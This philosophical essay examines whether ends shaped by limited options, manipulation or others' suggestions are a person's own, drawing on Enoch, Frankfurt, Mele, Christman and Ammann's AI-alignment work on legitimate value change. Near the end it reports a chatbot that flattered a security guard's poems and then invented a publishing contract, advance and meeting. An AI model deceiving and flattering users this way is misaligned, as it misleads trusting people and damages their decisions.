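Colburn thinks it makes no difference why the grapes were out of reach, but Enoch thinks the reason can matter a great deal. His main example draws on reports by the philosopher Serene Khader. In it, a young woman grows up in a highly conservative society where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She too starves herself for them, and prefers to.

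She might also approve of this preference, approve of that approval, and so on, with no desire to rebel. An endorsement account would then have to call the preference her own. Enoch thinks that such complete agreement among her attitudes may only show how deeply she is oppressed.

Enoch argues that a woman could autonomously want something this bad for her. Another woman might make the same sacrifice out of pure love in a place where nobody expects it of wives, and the preference would be her own however unwise it was. Conversely, someone might use unjust means to turn another person's bad preferences into good ones, and the improvement would not make them that person's own. So the fault in the first woman's preference must come from its history.

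Enoch proposes that a preference is not fully autonomous if conditions that violate the person's own rights shaped it in the appropriate way. Someone who acts on such a preference is more like a person being used in other people's plans than one directing her own life.

This charge doesn't apply to the original fox. Enoch thinks there is something irrational about the fox, because he changed his mind for the wrong kind of reason. If someone offered you a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even, the money would be a reason to get yourself to believe it, but not evidence that it was true. Likewise, the fox's relief makes giving up the grapes attractive without making the grapes any worse. But this irrationality doesn't make his preference any less his own, and nobody has wronged him.

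Suppose the fox was entitled to the grapes and could easily have reached them, but Aesop took them away. Enoch says that if the fox then comes to prefer going without them, this preference is not autonomous.

A preference can also result from injustice and still be the person's own. Someone kidnaps a man and keeps him for years in a room with little in it except a piano. The man comes to love playing it and still does after his release. Enoch regards this love as the man's own because the injustice of his confinement is incidental to it, whereas the starving woman's preference responds to the injustice itself. Enoch admits that he cannot fully explain the difference. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so that a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice is and the more it shaped the preference.

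The firm's form shows how far Enoch and Colburn differ. A clerk may have left the fourth post off by mistake, or a manager may have left it off to keep it for his nephew, although the firm's rules entitled the surveyor to apply. Her scorn for the post grows the same way in both cases, and her friend's remark would dispel it just as well. Colburn would judge her preference the same either way. By Enoch's criterion, only the manager's conduct could make it less her own.

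The manager certainly acted worse than the clerk, but it is less clear that he did anything worse to her preference. If he was counting on her to lose interest and not object, he used her wants to direct her life, and it is fair to call her a "pawn". If he never thought about her, the better complaint seems to be that he cheated her out of a job.

### Pettigrew's activist

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, argues that injustice can shape preferences without making them less autonomous. He imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prides himself on solving his problems alone. The man cannot stop the street attacks or police intimidation by himself, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists, though he dislikes their commitment to acting together. Over the years, the shared work becomes a large part of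 what gives his life meaning. Even if he could now end the homophobia by himself, he would rather do it with his allies.

Oppression produced this preference by making it impossible for him to succeed on his own. By Enoch's criterion, the preference should therefore be less than autonomous, but Pettigrew hesitates to say so.

Enoch could reply by appealing to an exception he allows. People can make a preference their own by endorsing it later, perhaps with a full understanding of what was wrong with its origin. The activist came to value the group knowing exactly why he had joined. But if endorsement has some authority after all, Enoch has to explain why the activist's approval counts and the starving woman's does not. He suggests that the motives behind the approval must be free of the original defect. This may well separate the two cases, but it requires us to investigate the history of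 a person's approval as well as that of her preference.

In another of Pettigrew's examples, a society believes that men have an innate wisdom and need no correction, so it never criticises boys. It gives girls plenty of freedom but criticises and punishes them when they are selfish, cruel or violent, as many people think good parents should. The women grow up with good values, while the men turn out rotten. The society is unjust to the women because it denies that they have the moral sense it credits to men, and their good values are adaptations to the restrictions it put on them. Pettigrew is reluctant to call these values any less the women's own.

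The discipline can be compared to the piano, though not exactly. The girls learned from being corrected, and the insulting theory merely explains why they and not their brothers got the lesson. But the theory is also the reason for the restrictions. Without a fuller account of "the appropriate way", it is hard to know whether the women's case meets that standard.

Pettigrew also objects that the criterion may be circular. He imagines a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others and those open to men reward the pursuit of their own interests. Women grow up moderately altruistic and men moderately self-centred, and everyone gets a role that suits them. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether it satisfies people's preferences, not counting any that are adaptive in the bad way. But according to Enoch, whether a preference is adaptive in the bad way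 depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter, not just that it would be hard to discover.

This worry is most serious for someone who judges justice mainly by satisfied preferences. Enoch, however, speaks of rights and entitlements. If the women have a right to compete for the other roles and the society bars them, it wrongs them even if they would never apply. But the objection shows that he needs an account of those rights that doesn't depend on what people have come to want. For example, a firm might train its staff to want exactly the posts it has to fill. Its surveys would show a satisfied staff, so we would need other evidence to tell whether it treated them fairly.

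### In the fox's defence

La Fontaine ends his fable by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. The question is reasonable, since a person who kept yearning for everything she couldn't have would be miserable and get little done. Bruckner (2009, *In defense of adaptive preferences*) argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He includes preferences that people first form in response to their options, as well as those that change. He relies on the person's own appraisal of a preference to separate the good ones from the bad.

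This approach is attractive in the surveyor's case because, if she reflects on her preference for the planning office and approves of it, nobody in personnel has to judge whether she really means it. But the starving woman also approves of her preference. If the conditions that shaped a preference also shaped the person's appraisal of it, the appraisal is weak evidence that the preference is her own.

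Enoch agrees that adapting is often sensible, and he thinks it is an important means of survival for some people living under oppression. Pettigrew points out that everyone's options are limited and many of everyone's preferences adapt to them, so if adaptation alone removed a choice's protection from interference, very few choices would be protected.

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) concludes that philosophers should stop concentrating on adaptation. He takes no stand on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, adaptation cannot be the reason. The accounts above give him some support. Colburn finds the same covertness in a cinema where nobody lacked an option, and Enoch blames injustice, which can damage people's preferences in ways other than adaptation.

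*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, a reply to Dorsey, traces the problem to an unusual error of reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. For example, a fox who has always insisted on good fruit might still insist on it, but now use "good" to mean growing near the ground. If people do reason this way, some adaptive preferences are defective. But this would not count against the teenager who lost interest in composing, as long as she still means the same things by "music" and "worthwhile".

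Telling a poor woman that her preferences are not really hers can sound like an insult on top of her poverty. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader tries to identify the preferences that should worry development workers without claiming that the women who have them lack autonomy. She looks for preferences that are at odds with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person might well change if she had better conditions and a chance to examine them. Testing the last criterion is like giving the fox a ladder, except that the conditions of a whole life have to change. Until they do, an outsider can only suspect that a woman's preferences are adaptive, and the sensible next step is to talk to her. She may be eating less because that is the best bargain she can strike with her husband's family, in which case she has not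 adapted her preferences.

Rosa Terlazzo's *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016) also directs the criticism away from the person. As Enoch describes her account, she evaluates a preference by how it came about, particularly the value of the options the person had at the time, rather than by what it is for. Two women may therefore want the same thing while only one has a preference that should trouble us, and the fault will be in what her society offered her.

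Enoch agrees that the fault is in the situation, and he separates two values that people call autonomy. The starving woman lacks the first, which is living by commitments that are truly one's own. The second, which he calls sovereignty, is having the last word about one's life, and she still has sovereignty when she refuses the food. So even if her preference is not fully hers, it doesn't follow that anyone may make her eat. He adds that if a bad option really is the best one a woman has, taking it away without changing what made it the best only injures her further. Similarly, someone can criticise the firm's form without thinking less of the employee who is pleased with her post.

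### The option she had never heard of

In all these cases people knew, or had some idea, what they could not have. But the surveyor reading the assistant's four suggestions had never thought of running a food bank, so she had no desire to run one that she could give up, and she does not disparage food banks.

Elster would find no sour grapes here. Sour grapes begin with a belief that some option is closed, and she has no belief about the food bank. Her wish to teach passes his test because she was free not to teach and knew it. The test can't be applied to a preference for teaching over the food bank, because she has never compared the two and has no such preference.

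Colburn's account is harder to apply. Part of the reason she chose teaching may be that she did not know about the food bank. That explanation is hidden from her, and it would stop being true once she learned of it, because she would then know about the food bank. Read literally, his definition might therefore count every choice made in ignorance of an option as covertly influenced, which is far too broad. He can reply that her ignorance explains only why she did not choose something else. She wants to teach because she likes explaining things and thinks the work worthwhile, and an onlooker would give the same explanation. She could also learn of the omission and keep her goal without embarrassment, unlike the fox.

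Enoch distinguishes between conditions that limit a person's options and conditions that shape her preferences. Someone who picks the best of a poor selection may have preferences that are entirely her own. The missing food bank limited what the surveyor considered, but Enoch's criterion doesn't apply unless its absence both wronged her and shaped her preferences. Bruckner could point to her approval of her own goal, and Khader would hardly consider teaching arithmetic a threat to her flourishing. Terlazzo would look at the options she had, which were decent and may even have been an adequate range.

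Enoch remarks in a note that mere ignorance, like false belief, can sometimes undermine the value of autonomy, but he does not say when. Ignorance of an option cannot always do this, because everyone is ignorant of some options. Plausibly, ignorance matters more the more seriously she would have considered the option, and she would probably have considered the food bank seriously, because her twin, who has the same tastes, chose it.

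The ladder shows whether the fox's opinion of the grapes was sincere. She has no opinion about the food bank yet, so telling her about it would give her the chance to form one. The timing matters because if she rings her twin during her week of thought, she can compare the two plans before she is attached to either. If she rings two years later, she will already be a teacher, and she may turn down the food bank for the sake of pupils she would never have met had she chosen it at first.

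## The brainwashed philosopher: the same end reached by two histories

Suppose the surveyor hears about the food bank two years late and turns it down because she would miss her pupils. She has compared her goal with an alternative and is glad to want what she wants. On an endorsement account, this approval makes the goal her own, no matter who suggested it.

Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known account of this kind in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). First-order desires are desires to do things, and animals have them too. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Frankfurt was mainly interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. His contrasting example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them.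 The doctor wants to want the drug, but he has no intention of taking it, so he doesn't want that desire to move him to act.

Frankfurt then compared several addicts. An unwilling addict wants his desire to stay clean to win, and when it loses, the craving that moves him seems to be a force other than his own. A wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires wins. A willing addict is pleased with his craving, and Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* describes him as ready to do whatever is necessary to get it back if he loses it. The surveyor is like the willing addict in this respect, because she would try to revive her enthusiasm for teaching fractions if it faded.

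Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also held that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her. He added that the process of identifying must meet certain procedural constraints, which would presumably rule out approval given under hypnosis.

Frankfurt added no such constraint. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, quotes him as saying that it is what we are, "rather than the history of our development, that counts". Frankfurt held a person responsible for acting on a desire, however he came by it, if he is wholeheartedly behind it and it fits with the rest of his mind. This makes the surveyor's case easy, because she doesn't need to have created her own character, which nobody can do, and nobody needs to inspect the list she chose from.

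Approval is probably not necessary for an end to be one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people don't fully approve of many things that are authentically part of them. The surveyor may wish she cared less about outdoing her twin, but the rivalry is still hers. When someone chooses from another person's menu, the more important question is whether approval is sufficient.

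### Defending a choice one did not make

If approval settles whose end it is, people need to be able to tell what they approve of. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested something close to this ability in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. For three of the fifteen pairs each person saw, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had turned down.

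People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. Counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. When people missed a swap, they explained the choice they had not made much as they explained their real choices. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. When they asked the people who had noticed nothing whether they would spot such a swap, 84% said they would.

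Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, so the group went on to study opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people to mark on a paper survey how far they agreed with statements about moral principles and current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale. When people turned the page, a lightly glued slip came off and exposed new wording that reversed two of the statements but left their marks unchanged. The experimenter then asked them to explain some of their answers. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally at least once for the opposite of the view they had originally marked.

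In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues used a similar trick during a Swedish election campaign. They altered voters' answers on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, so that each voter seemed to support the opposite coalition. Voters detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the false summary of their views. Afterwards, up to 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions.

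In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked people for their opinions again a week later. The opinions had moved towards the false answers, and they had moved further among people who had given arguments for them. A second experiment showed the same pattern. Politeness does not easily explain this shift, though it might explain the initial answers, since it is awkward to correct a stranger and people may suppose they misread the statement the first time.

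Other groups have reproduced the basic effect, with qualifications. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A Massive Experiment on Choice Blindness in Political Decisions*, found it in Argentina but saw no change in how people intended to vote. People were less confident about the altered answers even when they had not noticed the alteration, so some trace of the original opinion seems to have survived. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* When a trained interviewer helped people describe how they had made a choice, they detected 80% of the swaps.

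A defender of endorsement can use this last result. The people in the original experiments answered on the spot, while the surveyor thought for a week and has since taught for two years. Careful reflection may well be more reliable than a quick explanation. But the defender then has to say how much reflection is enough, and of what kind. If approving when asked were sufficient, a person in the moral survey who approved of a ban on surveillance and, minutes later, approved of surveillance itself would hold both opinions as her own.

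The experiments also suggest a risk when a proposer keeps the record of what a person has said. Suppose a careers adviser reads from the wrong file and tells the surveyor that she preferred the housing charity. If she then gives three good reasons for preferring it, they are poor evidence that she ever did. Worse, giving them may lead her to prefer it.

### Ann and Beth

In the experiments, people gave their approval too easily. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a case in which a person's approval is as careful and stable as anyone could want, because someone else has manufactured it.

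Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has examined and refined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and they conclude that it is how she ranks her values. A team of brainwashers then gives Beth the same ranking and erases whatever competes with it. Neither woman knows about any of this.

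Beth is surprised to find that she loves working all weekend and that seeing her friends now bores her. She supposes she had grown tired of her old life without noticing. When she reflects carefully on her new values, she fully endorses them, just as Ann endorses hers.

By Frankfurt's standard, the two women do not differ. But Mele thinks Beth is significantly unfree in this part of her life and Ann is not. Since their present psychology is the same in the relevant respects, the difference must lie in how they came to have it. McKenna compares freedom, on this view, to a sunburn. Two burns can look identical, but only the one caused by the sun is a sunburn.

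A remark in Frankfurt's early paper might have helped him here. In a passage quoted by Pomona College, he wrote that a person can feel a lack of freedom on realising that his will matches his second-order volitions by "only a happy chance" and not through his own doing. Beth's will matches hers through the dean's doing, although she doesn't realise it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Manipulated Agents* suggests that Frankfurt could instead say that a manipulated person doesn't really identify with her new desires, because she is not herself. But either reply would abandon his claim that history is irrelevant, and the reviewer doubts whether he would agree to such a move.

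McKenna instead defends Frankfurt's view with a case of his own. A god creates Suzie Instant in a moment as a healthy woman of thirty. She has the values, self-control and memories of a normal life, but the memories are false. The same god creates Suzie Normal as a single cell and leaves her to grow up normally. At thirty she happens to match Suzie Instant exactly. Both women then face the same choice and act on the same values. McKenna argues that if Suzie Normal acts freely, it seems arbitrary to deny that Suzie Instant does too merely because she was made in a moment instead of developing over thirty years. And if having no real past doesn't make Suzie Instant unfree, it is harder to see why an odd past should make Beth unfree.

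McKenna also offers several explanations of why Beth's case troubles us even if she is responsible for what she now does:

- Ann is responsible for more than Beth is. She is responsible for having become the person she is as well as for how she acts.
- The dean has done Beth a terrible wrong, and we may fear that holding her responsible means overlooking it.
- We may have good reasons to go easy on Beth that do not show she is blameless, just as we may go easy on a child who lied while bullies were tormenting him.

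He adds that if Beth cheated us out of money, we would probably resent her as we would anyone else, even if we knew she had been brainwashed.

This is a reasonable defence of Frankfurt's view of responsibility, but it gives less support to an endorsement account of authorship. We could sensibly blame Beth for being rude to a student on a Sunday afternoon and still doubt that spending every Sunday in the office is an end of her own. McKenna himself cites the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's point that, in one sense of the word, the dean has violated Beth's autonomy. The dean robbed her of a character she had made for herself and gave her another. That is a good reason to say her new end is less her own than Ann's is, whoever is to blame for what she does in pursuit of it.

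It also shows how Beth differs from Suzie Instant. Nobody overruled Suzie's earlier values, because she had none. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, allows for this difference by requiring only that a person lack a certain kind of history. A positive requirement, that she have the right kind of history, would rule out anyone with no past. He is not sure that a person like Suzie is possible, but he thinks that if she is, she might be responsible for the first thing she ever does.

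His condition, which he proposes for moral responsibility, has four parts. An agent is not responsible for an action if:

1. for years, until manipulators got hold of him, his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing;
2. he was responsible for having those values;
3. recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed his values so that the action became attractive;
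4. because of the change, he either cannot bring himself to do otherwise, or could do so only by drawing on other values that the manipulators gave him.

The condition best fits one of Mele's starker examples, in which a very kind person who worked hard to become kind wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. Beth may not meet it, since she was already a philosopher and probably wanted to work on the occasional Saturday. Mele presents meeting the condition as one way of losing responsibility, so Beth's not meeting it doesn't show that her new end is her own.

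The surveyor falls well outside it. She had no settled values that ruled out teaching, and a list of four suggestions did not erase any. A negative condition suits ends chosen from menus better than a positive one does. She need not show that her wish to teach has sound origins going back to childhood, as long as nothing of the wrong sort happened along the way. It is hard to say what counts as the wrong sort when the influences are much milder than brainwashing.

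### Asking Beth what she thinks of it

John Christman's 1991 test of autonomy, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), depends on the person's own response to how her desire developed. She is autonomous with respect to the desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

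The surveyor passes the test easily, because she watched her wish to teach develop over a week and could have stopped thinking about it whenever she liked. Most people would also pass for the many desires they acquired without noticing, such as a fondness for the food they grew up with, because they would not have objected if they had noticed. So the test does not require people to have planned their own characters.

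Beth seems to fail. She had already resisted the dean's ordinary persuasion, so she would surely have told the brainwashers to stop if she had woken up and seen them at work.

But this answer depends on when she wakes up. Suppose the work takes all night. At midnight she would be horrified, but by five in the morning, with most of Ann's values in place, she might ask the team to finish quickly so that she could get to the office. If someone showed her the dean's complete file the next day, she might be grateful, because by her new standards he has rescued her from wasting her life at dinner parties. If we ask her only then, she passes the test because the process it was meant to detect has already changed the values she judges by.

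Christman's further conditions don't clearly prevent this. The brainwashers may have inhibited Beth's reflection during the night, but the next day she reflects as well as Ann does. Mele notes that the rationality requirement originally covered only reflection on how a desire developed, and that Christman told him he wanted to require present rationality too. This improves the test for people who have become confused, but it doesn't change Beth's case, because she is lucid.

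Endorsement accounts have the same problem, since the woman who starved herself for her family approved of doing so. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, concludes that authentic values need a causal history free of coercion and manipulation. This directly rules out Beth's values as authentic, but we must be able to recognise manipulation without asking her.

Perhaps we can tell whether Beth's new end is her own by asking what she would have thought before the change. Her earlier opinion of the process is a better guide than her earlier opinion of the result, because people are often wrong about what they will come to value. If an end counted as the surveyor's own only when she would have approved of it beforehand, she could not acquire any end that would once have surprised her, as teaching might have done. She would not have minded reading a few suggestions and thinking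 them over, even if she had been sure that nothing would come of it, whereas Beth would have minded the brainwashing whatever came of it.

We can put a similar question to Beth as she is now. Suppose we tell her that another dean secretly had a colleague brainwashed into caring about nothing except golf. Like Ann, she will presumably think this outrageous, since the team that changed how she ranks philosophy had no need to change her opinion of doing such things to people. She then has to explain why her own case is any better. She can't do this by saying that philosophy is better than golf, because she objects to the secret brainwashing.

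Asking Beth works only because the brainwashers left part of her judgment unchanged. If the dean had also had them make her approve of secret brainwashing, no question we asked her would reveal anything wrong. Her answers are evidence about her history, and good evidence when the brainwashing was narrow, but they cannot make that history acceptable.

Even if Beth condemns what the dean did, she may want to go on working all weekend. Christman acknowledged that people can judge a trait differently from the way it developed. For example, someone may love being able to play the piano but hate how she learned. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) discusses the idea of "non-alienation" in Christman's more recent work, where the test is whether a person who reflected on how she acquired a trait would feel estranged from the trait itself. This test makes it easier to count the love of playing as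 the man's own when his kidnapper locked him in a room with a piano. He would have resisted his captivity every day, yet he does not feel estranged from his love of playing. But the test also makes it easier to count Beth's devotion to work as her own, since she may not feel estranged from anything.

The captive and Beth differ in the experience they had to judge from. The captive came to love music by playing for years and hearing what he played, so the kidnapper did not put that love into him. Beth never compared her old life with her new one while she could still see the attractions of both. She could partly make up for this now by spending a month with the friends she has dropped and seeing whether their company is as dull as she thinks. If she then came back to the office, she would have a better claim that the end is her own than she had on the first morning, although she would still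 have been judging her friends' company by her new values.

### When the lower desire is the better witness

Marilyn Friedman's *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self* (1986) attacks the assumption that a person's higher-order wishes represent her. Friedman's example, discussed earlier under character planning, is a wife who hates washing her husband's dishes and wishes she didn't hate it. By Frankfurt's standard, she is like the unwilling addict: her wish to serve her husband contentedly represents her, while her loathing of the dishes is foreign to her and she would do well to overcome it.

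Friedman thought this could be the wrong way round. The woman's upbringing taught her what a good wife should want, and she now judges herself by that standard, but it did not make her enjoy the work. Her frustration may therefore be the part of her that the training did not change, and a more reliable guide to what she would want if she had not been trained.

Lower-order desires are not always more authentic than higher-order ones. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has good reason to side with his principles against his craving, and people can learn appetites as thoroughly as they learn ideals. Friedman herself suggested that a person should assess her desires by her principles, and also her principles by how she feels when she lives by them.

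This suits the surveyor, who learned much about her goal only after adopting it. If she approved of teaching in principle but came home miserable every Wednesday, her misery would be a reason to doubt the goal, and not just her stamina. It matters especially when the proposer has supplied the standards along with the options. An adviser might tell her that a useful retirement is one that reaches the most people, then offer her four ways to do that. She could agree with him completely and still keep wishing to work with one pupil at a time. On Friedman's view, she shouldn't dismiss the wish merely because it conflicts with her considered opinion, which came partly from the adviser.

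Beth has less of this sort of evidence. In Mele's story, the brainwashers erase all her competing values, so she feels no inner resistance. Her only evidence is her surprise, which she has already explained away.

### Two people who come to love jazz

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, illustrates the contrast between histories with two more ordinary cases. Daniel dozes off at a jazz concert that a friend has taken him to, but he suspects the music has something valuable in it that he cannot yet hear. He listens attentively for several weeks, goes to more concerts, and gradually comes to love jazz. Elsa doesn't care for jazz either, but she joins a cult that venerates it. The cult uses coercive psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make all its members love jazz, and Elsa comes to love it too.

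Daniel and Elsa both now love jazz, and Ammann thinks the problem in Elsa's case is how she came to love it, not jazz itself. Ammann calls a change in someone's values legitimate or illegitimate depending on how it came about, borrowing the word from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. Her criterion is self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the change herself and whether she could slow, stop or redirect it as it happened. Daniel could have stayed at home on any evening. Elsa may have gone freely to her first meeting, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to turn back.

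This avoids one problem with Christman's test. We can look at what she was able to do at each stage of the process, instead of waiting for a verdict from the person it produced.

It doesn't avoid the problem entirely. After six months, Elsa might find the door unlocked and have no wish to leave. If being able to stop means only that nobody would prevent her, she can stop. If it also means being able to want to stop, Daniel may lose that ability too, since he is unlikely to want to give up jazz once he loves it. The difference seems to be that Daniel's wish to stop faded because of what he heard in the music, while the cult changed Elsa's by means that had little to do with what jazz is like. Self-determination therefore needs some account of which influences work through a person's own judgement.

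Ammann presents the criterion as a starting point and adds a harder case, in which Finley has no opinion about jazz until a video recommendation system starts showing them clips about how wonderful it is. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed and is going to concerts and reading books about jazz. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley had no earlier sense that jazz was worth pursuing, the company's profits may have shaped the recommendations more than concern for Finley's tastes did, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann considers the change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

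The surveyor falls between Daniel and Finley. Like Finley, she had never thought of her new interest until a machine suggested it. But she had asked for suggestions, and she already wanted to be useful, which is a vaguer version of Daniel's inkling. She also spent her week of thought away from the assistant, so it could not give her more reasons to teach while she was deciding.

One commenter on Ammann's essays objected that a change can be acceptable even if the person cannot correct its course. If someone has to cross a hanging bridge where stopping halfway risks injury, it may be sensible to commit to going all the way. A person might similarly accept a change in her values if she endorses it now and would still endorse it if she knew much more. The commenter therefore wanted to separate whether a change is legitimate, which depends on the process, from whether it is acceptable, which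 also depends on the person's opinion.

Ammann acknowledged that this was a strong point but doubted that we can rely on what a better-informed version of someone would endorse. There may be several such versions who disagree, and we can't consult them. She accepted that her criterion would sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would normally rule out pressing a button that magically made everybody peaceful. But she thought abandoning it would risk much worse outcomes.

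The bridge doesn't seem to mean that we must drop the criterion, because someone can direct a process by deciding beforehand not to interrupt it. If the surveyor signs up for a year's teacher training and asks her twin to stop her from quitting in the first month, she gives up some control over the year, but she uses her own judgement in doing so. It matters that she knew what she was agreeing to. Elsa could not have agreed to the cult's methods at her first meeting unless someone had told her about them.

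Another reader worried that powerful people have caused many past changes in values for their own purposes. His examples were jingoism and the part of people's desire for career success that neither money nor enjoyment of the work explains. Ammann agreed, and said that nobody can get outside the surroundings that formed them, although some processes may occasionally help people see past those surroundings. Society as a whole faces Beth's difficulty, because we use values with a doubtful history to decide which histories are doubtful. That is a reason to be modest about any verdict, but we can still distinguish Daniel from Elsa, as that reader presumably would.

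### Keeping someone as she is

So far, the worry has been that a proposer might change a person's ends in the wrong way. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, calls for AI systems that avoid causing illegitimate changes in people's values and also avoid preventing legitimate ones.

Ammann argues in her essays that blocking legitimate change can wrong people too. A society that systematically stopped people from taking up pursuits like Daniel's would restrict their freedom to shape their own lives. She adds that people who want to be free to develop their own values have reason to grant others the same freedom. She also cites John Stuart Mill's point that we have often been wrong about what is valuable and should protect our ability to change our minds.

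This can happen without anyone forbidding anything. Ammann builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which stating a value too precisely leaves people less able to improve their understanding of it. A school that cares about education adopts grade averages as a measure of it. Grades are useful because they let people compare work in mathematics with work in history. But pupils and teachers then focus on whatever raises the average and stop noticing things it leaves out, such as curiosity, so they have fewer chances to discover that it is a poor measure.

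Her example for AI is George, who asks an assistant to help him choose a new hobby or find a community to join. If the assistant fits its suggestions to a fixed set of values it presumes he already has, he is less likely to come across anything he could learn to value. The surveyor's assistant might have done the same. If it had known about her thirty-odd years in the profession, it might have suggested four committees that needed somebody who understood boundaries, and she would probably have found all of them sensible.

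A proposer therefore can't stay neutral just by suggesting what the person already wants. The assistant that suggested teaching influenced her, but the one that suggested committees would have too, by helping to keep her as she was. That influence would have been harder to detect, because Christman's test concerns how a desire developed, and she would have developed no new desire. An endorsement account wouldn't detect it either, because she would be content.

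Keeping George as he is may not wrong him. He can ignore the assistant and go to the jazz club, and the assistant has no general duty to broaden his mind. The complaint that he is wronged is stronger if he asked for something new, if he consults the assistant about most things, or if everybody around him uses a similar one, so that he seldom hears of anything it leaves out.

A commenter objected more radically that people's final values are the ones they do not want to lose, so the change Ammann describes must be in their instrumental values. On this view, the only thing to protect is people's ability to work out what their final values are and how to serve them. The commenter admitted that people are not coherent enough to have fixed final values, and often can't tell final from instrumental ones, but thought they should find out what their final values are and keep them unchanged.

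This is plausible for some ends. The surveyor, for example, would not want a list of suggestions to stop her caring about her grandchild. But her wish to be useful was still too vague to be kept unchanged in this way. We could call teaching a new end or a better way of serving the old one, but in either case an assistant that offered only committees would have hindered her.

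## The security guard's poems: choosing a future one does not yet understand

A proposer can also do harm by encouraging a pursuit that somebody already has. Eugene Yu Ji's 2026 preprint, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, opens with an example from a 2025 report by Gao in the Chinese magazine *Phoenix Weekly*. A security guard in Guangdong worked twelve-hour shifts and spent his spare time reading and writing poems. Hardly anyone would discuss them with him at length, but a chatbot would. It praised his work and answered whenever he turned to it.

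Over several months, the chatbot moved from praising his poems to making promises about them. It told him that they deserved public inscription and suggested that he license the copyright. It then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract for him, with an advance of 100,000 yuan and 30% of the royalties, and named a real place in his town where he should look for an agent and sign. He prepared carefully for the meeting, but it never happened. When he realised that the chatbot had made everything up, he printed more than five hundred pages of their conversations and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

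Bond (2026), in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, reports an experience similar to his. Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter, began using ChatGPT to outline and workshop her screenplays, but in the spring of 2025 she went down what Bond calls a rabbit hole for two months.

### What was false and what was not

The guard did write poems after work, but the contract, the agent and the appointment were false. Ji does not say whether the guard had hoped to be a published poet before the chatbot brought it up, and the answer affects whether we should call that end his own.

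Keeping the appointment was an instrumental end that depended entirely on a false belief, so he no longer had a reason to pursue it once he learned the truth. Writing poems did not depend on the contract. Becoming a published poet is harder to classify. If he had wanted this for years, the chatbot deceived him only about how close he was. If he first wanted it because somebody seemed to be offering 100,000 yuan, the deception helped to produce the end, and he has good reason to ask whether he still wants it.

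The guard also cannot rely on anything the chatbot told him about his poems, including its praise. A real offer would have been evidence that they were good, since a publisher who risks that much money on a poet presumably thinks so. This offer was fake, so it is not evidence of their quality, though the poems may still be good.

So a person can be wrong about how an end will turn out without its being any less his own. By Christman's test, the guard would surely have resisted the process that led him to expect a contract if he had seen how it worked, but he need not have objected to anything that led him to write.

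### How much one has to understand

Medical ethics has a developed account of how much a person must understand. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp analysed consent as a kind of autonomous action. On their account, a person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences. An action is either intentional or not, but the other two conditions come in degrees.

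Full understanding would mean grasping every relevant truth about the action and about the foreseeable results of doing it or not doing it. Hardly any patient achieves this. Faden and Beauchamp therefore asked for substantial understanding, which means grasping the material facts, including those the patient herself considers important to her decision. A singer about to have neck surgery must understand that it could damage her voice, but she doesn't need to know how the anaesthetist will calculate the dose.

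The guard understood writing poems perfectly well, but he did not substantially understand what he was doing when he prepared for the appointment, because whether a publisher exists is clearly material.

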